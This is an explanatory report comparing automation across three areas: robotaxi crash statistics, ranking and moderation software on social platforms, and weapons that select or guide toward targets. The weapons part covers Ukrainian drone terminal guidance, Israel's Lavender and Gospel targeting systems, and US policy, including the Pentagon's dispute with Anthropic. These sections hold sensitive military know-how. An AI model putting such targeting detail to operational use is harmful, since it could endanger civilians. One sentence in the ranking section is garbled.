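Waymo's researchers have compared its crash rate with that of human drivers in several peer-reviewed papers, the most recent covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo now applies the same basic method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
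| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and injuries to anyone involved, whether or not they were in the Waymo.

Human crash rates are difficult to estimate because people often don't report minor crashes, while companies must report even minor ones involving their automated cars. Waymo's researchers start from police records for the counties where the cars run and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, which tend to have more crashes. For injuries, they also adjust for the estimated 32% of crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three quarters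 lower than the human rate.

These choices matter most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who work mainly from police records for the wider urban area and make neither adjustment, arrive at 1.27. Because these estimates of how often people crash differ fivefold, the exact percentage by which Waymo outperforms human drivers deserves little weight, but both comparisons favour Waymo by a wide margin.

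Teoh and colleagues' study is the most useful check on Waymo's work because it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, though it relies on Waymo for the mileage. The researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and other cases that didn't belong. They read the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin their rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

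The pattern of crashes supports the result. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymos rear-ended another car twice, while other cars rear-ended Waymos 13 times. Rear-end collisions also make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes in Waymo's newer data, and a car can be hit from behind even if it brakes promptly.

Insurance claims provide another comparison, which depends more on who was liable. In a peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so very little of Waymo's advantage comes from its cars being newer.

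All of these studies compare Waymo with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Its advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crash sample were empty, which left fewer people to hurt, though this can't explain the airbag figures. The results also cover only one company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as limiting the conclusion to cars running "on a limited scale".

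Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, claims that robotaxis have a safety record about ten times better than human drivers', according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). That may be right, but nobody can assess it without the crash counts and the human benchmark used for the comparison.

### Why deaths are still uncertain

In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, one would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

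At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in three, their rate would look like half the human one, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo also drives largely on slow city streets, where fatal crashes are probably rarer, so the expected number may be below six, which would make the test even weaker. Waymo says that it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't show that deaths have fallen.

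### Failures and recalls

The most damaging crash for a driverless car company happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, which made this case hard to foresee. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

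Waymo issued its first recall after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted how it would move. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same unusual mistake on the same morning, but two copies of one program can easily do so. A recall of this kind is a software update, which corrects the fault across the whole fleet. Later recalls addressed problems with a utility pole, with gates and chains across roads, and, in December 2025, with cars that passed stopped school buses.

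Children remain a particular worry. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo struck and slightly injured a nine-year-old in a school zone. But Hubbard reports that overall collisions in California, counting any contact however slight, fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, even though the cars drove 18% more miles.

### Two decades of forecasts

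In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules for a computer. In 2010 Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with people aboard ready to take over.

After that, most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of Phoenix. Ford announced in 2016 that it would mass-produce a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing by 2021, and in 2022 it gave up on the company developing the technology. In April 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. By December 2026 there were a little over 1,300, according to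 a crowd-sourced count Kothari cites in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Musk's pay package now includes a target of a million robotaxis.

One reason to discount these forecasts is that many of the forecasters had cars or shares to sell. Another is that they extrapolated from demonstrations. Most of the work in automating driving turned out to be handling rare situations, but after five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a US government competition in 2005, it was natural to think that driving on city streets was a few years away.

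The delay is weaker evidence about how fast a service expands once it works. Kothari recalls that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. At its pace in the spring of 2026, it drove that distance in less than three weeks. Anyone who concluded in 2021 that driverless cars would never arrive would have been wrong within a few years, at least in Phoenix and San Francisco.

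The delay in self-driving cars is a poor guide to how soon AI will automate work where it can safely learn from its mistakes. Cars couldn't safely make millions of mistakes on the road, but a program that writes software can fail a test a thousand times in an afternoon without hurting anyone.

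## Sorting information

Ranking software can learn from mistakes that do little harm. If a social media feed shows someone a dull post, the person scrolls past and the company gets another example to train on. Partly for this reason, companies automated information sorting years before driverless cars carried paying passengers, and automation has gone much further in sorting than in driving. Software now orders most of what people see online and removes a lot of material before they see it.

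### How a ranking system works

When someone opens a feed, the software has about a second to pick a few dozen posts from hundreds of millions. In 2023 Twitter, the social network now called X, explained how its software did this. The software first gathered about 1,500 candidates, some from accounts the person followed and some from strangers. To find posts by strangers, it represented each user and post as a list of numbers, then looked for posts whose numbers were close to the user's. Next, a neural network estimated the probability that the person would react to each candidate in each of ten ways, such as liking it, replying to it or retweeting it (sharing it with their own followers). The software combined each post's ten probabilities into one score and ranked the posts by that score.

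The software calculates the score by multiplying each probability by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that reaction, and adding up the results. Suppose the candidates are a friend's holiday photo, a political insult and a ten-minute film about volcanoes. One set of weights counts a reply as 10 and a like or a long view as 1. Another counts a like as 5 and a reply or a long view as 1.

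| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a long view | Score if replies count most | Score if likes count most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 5% | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Political insult | 5% | 10% | 10% | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| Volcano film | 8% | 1% | 40% | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The reader, the posts and the predictions are the same in each case, but the first set of weights puts the insult at the top and the photo at the bottom, and the second set reverses the order. If long views counted as 5 and the other reactions as 1, the film would come first.

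Weights can also be negative. If the reader had a 2% chance of reporting the insult, and a report had a weight of −50, the insult's score under the first set of weights would fall from 1.15 to 0.15, and the insult would drop to last place.

Twitter's real ranking weights changed quickly. When the company published them at the end of March 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. By 5 April, a reply counted as much as 13.5 retweets, according to a copy of the weights in ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Narayanan explains that Twitter stored the weights separately from the ranking code because it needed to adjust them often. He considered the weights the most important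 thing the company revealed.

### Language models as rankers

Twitter's 2023 network used thousands of features, many designed by engineers. X (2026) has since published code for a new system, updated in May, and reports that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". The new ranker borrows its design from Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. It takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts how the user will respond to each new post, but it doesn't generate text. The system still uses hand-written rules, for example to drop posts the user has already seen and to stop one author from filling the feed.

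Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also replacing narrower ranking models with ones on the scale of large language models, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*. Meta's *2026* (2026) credits ranking improvements in the last quarter of 2025 with a 7% rise in views of ordinary Facebook posts and videos. PYMNTS reports that people worldwide spent over 8% more time on Facebook video in the first quarter of 2026, though better ranking may not explain all of the increase.

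### Search and written answers

A search engine keeps an index of web pages, finds the ones that match a query and ranks them, partly by how many other pages link to each one. The searcher then chooses from the ranked list, much as an officer may choose from targets that software has proposed.

An AI answer removes most of that choice. The search engine still retrieves pages, but a language model then reads them and writes a short summary, usually with a few links. Google began showing these summaries above its results across the United States in May 2024.

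The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. The participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that had one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for questions than for searches where someone wants a particular website.

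A persistent searcher can still find the right page on a badly ranked list, but if a written answer omits something important, the reader may have no way of knowing.

### Spam filters and moderation

A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam. It estimates the probability that a new message is spam and diverts the message if that probability is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more spam but diverts more real mail.

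Content moderation, the enforcement of a platform's rules and the law, involves the same trade-off. The software looks for violations such as fraud, nudity and threats, and the platform can remove an item, label it or show it to fewer people. Engineers measure the software's precision, which is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and its recall, which is the share of rule-breaking items that it flags.

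*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, so its software was usually right about what it flagged but missed nearly half of what it should have caught. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, and it probably didn't measure the same thing in both cases.

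### How much the machines decide

In the second quarter of 2021, 57% of the posts seen in Facebook's feed came from family and friends, according to Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021). In the second quarter of 2026, friends' posts made up 20.2% of views in the American feed, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). Another 36.6% of views went to recommended posts from people, pages and groups the user had no connection with, down slightly from 39.0% in the first quarter. The two reports' categories may not match exactly, but the fall in friends' share is too large for that to explain.

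Those figures leave out advertisements and anything people watch outside the main feed. Content from friends makes up an even smaller share when measured by time. In November 2025 a US federal court found that viewing content from friends accounted for 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram, SpaceDaily reported. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's product chief, said in January 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing on YouTube.

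The share of recommended posts understates how much the software affects what people see, because it also ranks friends' posts. A better measure is the share of people who use a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) surveyed active American users of X in July 2023 and found that 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The rest had switched to a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

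People ever did very little of this ranking. Before platforms ranked posts, users saw the newest ones first. In 2023, Twitter's system ran about 5 billion times a day and scored 1,500 candidate posts each time, which comes to 7.5 trillion scores a day. Someone who judged one post a second for eight hours a day would get through 28,800, so Twitter would have needed about 260 million people to do the work by hand.

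Moderation began as human work, and the European Union publishes the best data on how much of it is now automated. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must file a "statement of reasons" whenever they remove or restrict something. The form, described in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), records whether software found the item and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. Platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

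That 43% does not represent social media well. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* found that most statements in the database come from Google Shopping, and that nearly all of those concern product listings removed because they fell outside the marketplace's scope. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that eight large social platforms filed only 23.8% of the 1.49 billion statements submitted in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023.

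Trujillo and colleagues examined the 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated, and Pinterest labelled 99% as partially automated. X labelled almost none as automated, even though it often acted nearly instantly. Facebook and Instagram labelled none as fully automated, but Meta's separate transparency reports described extensive automation.

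If TikTok's labels are right, it alone made about 154 million fully automated decisions, or 24% of the total for all eight platforms. The true share is probably much higher, but the filings are too inconsistent to show how much higher.

They also don't show how often the software is wrong. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures over two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower. The figure also mixes decisions by people with decisions by machines. Platforms can tolerate this many mistakes because, unlike a car crash, the wrongful removal of a video can be undone.

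### Experiments on feeds

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to study more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. They moved a random group on each platform to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not measurably change. Garcia (*Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, 2023) concluded from this and three companion papers that changing feeds has limits as a way to reduce polarisation.

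Gauthier and colleagues tested both switching the algorithmic feed off and switching it on. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. For users who were already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political views, as in the Meta study.

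Switching the algorithmic feed on did affect political views. Among about 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, they shifted slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations.

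The explanation seems to be whom people follow. The algorithmic feed contained about 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept the accounts they already followed, so they still saw much of the same material.

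This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. Facebook's ranking may have influenced users' views years earlier, in a way that three months without it would not reverse. But Gauthier and colleagues' result doesn't prove that this happened on Facebook, because they studied another platform, in another year and under another owner. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and may be easier to influence.

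Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed only how much hostile political content people saw in their feeds. Their study, which *Science* published in 2025, involved 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked every political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another for a week, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

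Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.48. According to the researchers, each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. The effect is less certain than that comparison suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero, and the researchers didn't test whether it lasted.

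Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in hostility between the parties, which seems to conflict with this, but the two results can both be right. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, and the day after the intervention ended, they asked about a feeling it was designed to change. X's own algorithm, which Gauthier and colleagues tested, changed the whole mix of posts at once, including a large increase in entertainment. An experiment that switches "the algorithm" on or off tests one company's choice of weights at one time, and can't show what different weights would do.

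Piccardi and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted things. They suggest that a platform could reduce hostility without losing much engagement. I would not promise a platform that, because people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group.

That is a fall of about a sixth. It could be chance in a study of this size, but a company that advertises a 7% rise in views would want to know whether the fall is real.

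### Who sets the goals

Critics of ranked feeds argue that people no longer control what they see. Most users keep the default feed, and they can't see the weights or tell when a company changes them. The software also learns from what people do, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula did not seem to reward "dwelling", or pausing over a post, because rewarding it favours trashy content that people can't help staring at. X's 2026 list of predicted actions includes dwelling.

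The usual reply is that people set the software's goals. Users train it with every click, and they can mute or block accounts. Advertisers pay for the service, and X's code includes a component that keeps their advertisements away from sensitive posts. Company staff choose the weights.

A US court accepted a version of this reply in November 2025, when it rejected the government's claim that Meta was an illegal monopoly. The government had argued that Meta neglected posts from friends and family. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court concluded that Meta moved to strangers' videos in response to consumer preferences. The judge reasoned that these videos drew users to the apps, whatever users said they wanted.

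Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* objects that the published ruling blacks out the details of Meta's experiments, which probably measured things like time spent. This is a serious weakness in the court's reasoning, because time spent doesn't distinguish an hour of video that someone enjoyed from an hour that they regretted.

Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different decisions. Software selects which post comes next, almost always without anyone's approval. People still set the software's goals, but most of those people work for the platforms. Users can change a few settings. EU law, for example, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user.

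Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension re-ranked X's feed without the company's help and added only about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. A similar tool could let people choose their own ranking weights, though a machine would still do the sorting.

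## Weapons

For more than 40 years, some weapons have fired without a person approving each shot. Most are guns and missiles that defend against other missiles. In most documented attacks on people, vehicles and buildings up to late 2026, a person still chose the target, but software increasingly suggested the target or guided the weapon to it.

### Five functions and three roles for a person

In any attack, a person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it, track it if it moves, decide whether to attack it, and strike it. Machines took over these tasks at different times. Heat-seeking missiles have tracked and struck aircraft since the 1950s, but the pilot who fired one had already chosen which aircraft to hit. Recent AI has helped most with identification, because a neural network trained on labelled pictures can usually tell a tank from a tractor.

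Choosing whether to attack a target is harder to automate than identifying it, because a correctly identified tank may be parked beside a hospital, or its crew may be surrendering.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three arrangements, which the US military distinguishes by the operator's role, regardless of how advanced the software is.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Example |
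| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop (semi-autonomous) | Selects the target or group of targets | A guided missile fired at an aircraft the pilot has picked |
| On the loop (human-supervised) | Watches, and can halt an attack | A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode |
| Out of the loop (fully autonomous) | Decides when and where to switch the weapon on | Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives into them |

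None of these labels shows whether the person has the time or the information to make a real decision.

### Guns and missiles that fire automatically

US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, since 1980. In automatic mode, it performs all five functions against anything whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile. A sailor can stop it but may not have long to decide, since a missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers a mile in six seconds. CNN reported that in January 2024 a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down.

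In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences of this sort. Like robotaxis, these weapons work partly because people use them only in conditions that suit them. For example, very few objects fly fast and low straight at a warship, and almost none of them are civilian.

Automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft by mistake. During a naval exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing. Both crew members ejected and survived. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all, according to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. They also shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.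 The board found that Patriot ran largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, and it recommended more control by operators.

More control alone would not have been enough. In the British case, the software wrongly classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to believe it. People also make such mistakes when the software is right. In 1988 the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes ordered an attack on what turned out to be an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported it was descending towards them.

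### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

In Ukraine, a typical attack drone is a small aircraft carrying an explosive and a camera. A pilot wearing video goggles flies it by radio. The link often fails during the last few hundred metres, because jammers drown out the signal and hills and buildings block it as the drone drops towards its target.

Terminal guidance is a partial remedy for a lost link. The pilot picks out a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone into it. Because a person has found, identified and chosen the target, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definitions.

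Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Small drones still accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. A month later Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, reported that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit would take 1.3 drones on average instead of nearly seven.

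That fivefold gain is probably too high. It comes from people involved in Ukraine's drone programme rather than a controlled comparison, and the guided drones may have had better crews or easier targets. Watling and Reynolds's estimate implies that 20–40% of ordinary drones reach their targets. If 30% do, the gain is only 2.5-fold. An army losing most of its drones to jamming would still pay for that improvement.

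Drones already dominated the fighting when Bondar wrote, but few had AI guidance. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, about 10,000, or one in 200, had it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company Auterion would send Ukraine another 33,000 guidance kits.

The best-known attack to involve such software came in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at air bases. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones remotely and that software took over on some that lost their signal. The service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Neither count shows how many aircraft were hit by drones under software control.

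Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unspool a hair-thin optical fibre behind them, which gives the pilot a clear picture and leaves no radio signal to jam. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but a person stays in control until impact.

There is much less evidence that drones have chosen their own human targets. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya, which described drones programmed to attack without a data link as having "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The panel didn't establish that any of the drones had selected and killed a person by itself, and the Turkish manufacturer insisted that an operator had to approve each attack.

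Official warnings about autonomous weapons seem to disagree. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, states in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that these weapons "are already a reality". Yet its president and the UN secretary-general warned in August 2026 that the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Both can be true, since the well-documented autonomous weapons attack missiles and radars rather than humans.

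### Software that proposes targets

Targeting software works much like the ranking software behind a social media feed. It combines information such as phone records, drone footage and intercepted messages, estimates how likely each person or building is to be a military target, and gives officers a list.

The most detailed reporting concerns Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the armed forces, said in 2023 that the military used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. Sustained for a year, that rate would be a 730-fold increase. However, these figures only count targets, and Kohavi had reason to present the system favourably.

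In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a second system, Lavender, which rated people. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample by hand and found it to be about 90% accurate. After that, officers spent as little as 20 seconds on each name before approving it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the six, the army would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant.

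If those figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 26 eight-hour days. Lavender's precision, as the term is used in content moderation, was 90%, below the 96% that Facebook reports for its own software. Facebook can also restore posts deleted by mistake.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders can't check the figures of 37,000, 90% and 20 seconds, which all come from one investigation. The New York Times separately supported one part of it, reporting in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. People set that limit,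 and far fewer civilians would have died with the same software and a limit of zero.

The United States uses a targeting system called Maven. An official told Bloomberg in February 2024 that it had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. A study that year by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described an army unit that used Maven in exercises, where about 20 people did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the Iraq war. People approved targets in both cases, but each person in the smaller group had to approve far more of them.

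General-purpose models have since come into military use alongside these specialised systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic says that the department uses its model Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, among other things, and press reports say Claude was used in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. But in April 2026 there was no public evidence that the department had put any leading general-purpose model inside an autonomous weapon.

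### Why armed forces want more autonomy

Jamming and speed are reasons to automate the end of a drone attack, and automating the rest would let a force fly more drones than it has pilots. If every drone needs its own pilot, a force that wants a thousand in the air at once has to train, house and protect a thousand pilots. If software flew the drones, one person could direct dozens but could no longer look closely at each target.

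Even governments that would prefer to wait fear falling behind. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior American defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Competitors can make the same argument about the United States. Governments also worry that a rival might gain a lead through faster AI research.

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes its purpose as bringing together and improving military drone operations. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, it is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with changes in technology. Two months later the command was still being set up, and an internal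 memo set deadlines for finalising it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon's earlier Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but reportedly delivered hundreds.

### What holds autonomy back

Misidentification becomes a much bigger problem when a weapon searches for its own targets. Suppose a town has 1,000 vehicles, ten of them military, and a drone's software recognises 95% of military vehicles but mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military. If the drone examined every vehicle, it would flag nine or ten military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so about two thirds of its targets would be civilian. Terminal guidance mostly avoids this problem because a person has already picked the vehicle.

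An enemy will also try to make the software fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which engineers spent days training a system to detect US Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, though a human sentry would have noticed the box. Russia has laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. An American military official said this makes it hard for image-recognition software to recognise an aircraft.

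The laws of war are another constraint, because they require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Developers can, in principle, train software to distinguish fighters from civilians by showing it labelled examples, but nobody has a set of labelled examples of excessive harm, because what counts as excessive depends on the commander's aims at the time.

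It may also be unclear who is responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. A commander is responsible for the weapons a unit uses, but a conviction for a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. If an autonomous drone hits a school bus for reasons that neither its commander nor its programmer foresaw, a court may find nobody guilty. Commanders also have reason to be wary, since most don't want a weapon that might attack their own troops.

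### American rules and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term in a 2018 paper. An officer can meet the requirement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets.

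The Congressional Research Service explains that developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't keep an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to stop or get input from an operator. When machine learning changes how a weapon behaves, developers must repeat the tests, which makes it difficult to field a weapon that keeps learning. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

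These rules are now changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Five days later a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The bill would also require that operators can supervise a weapon and intervene, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. It largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from two Democrats that also sets a policy of "maximizing autonomy". The House version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's budget request would cut two thirds of the funding for the office that would check the weapons.

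The dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was willing to relax its terms but refused to allow two uses: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the best current models were not reliable enough to run them.

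On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A district court suspended them on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused Anthropic's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service describes this refusal as undoing the earlier order.

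The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight within the law. A commander can't have a company reviewing its usage policy in the middle of an operation. But American law has few rules on the reliability of AI models in weapons, so requiring their use to be "lawful" is a weak safeguard. Under the 2023 directive, a model as unreliable as Amodei described should fail the Pentagon's own tests, so Anthropic's refusal would change little. The refusal matters more if the rewritten directive weakens those tests.

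### The talks in Geneva

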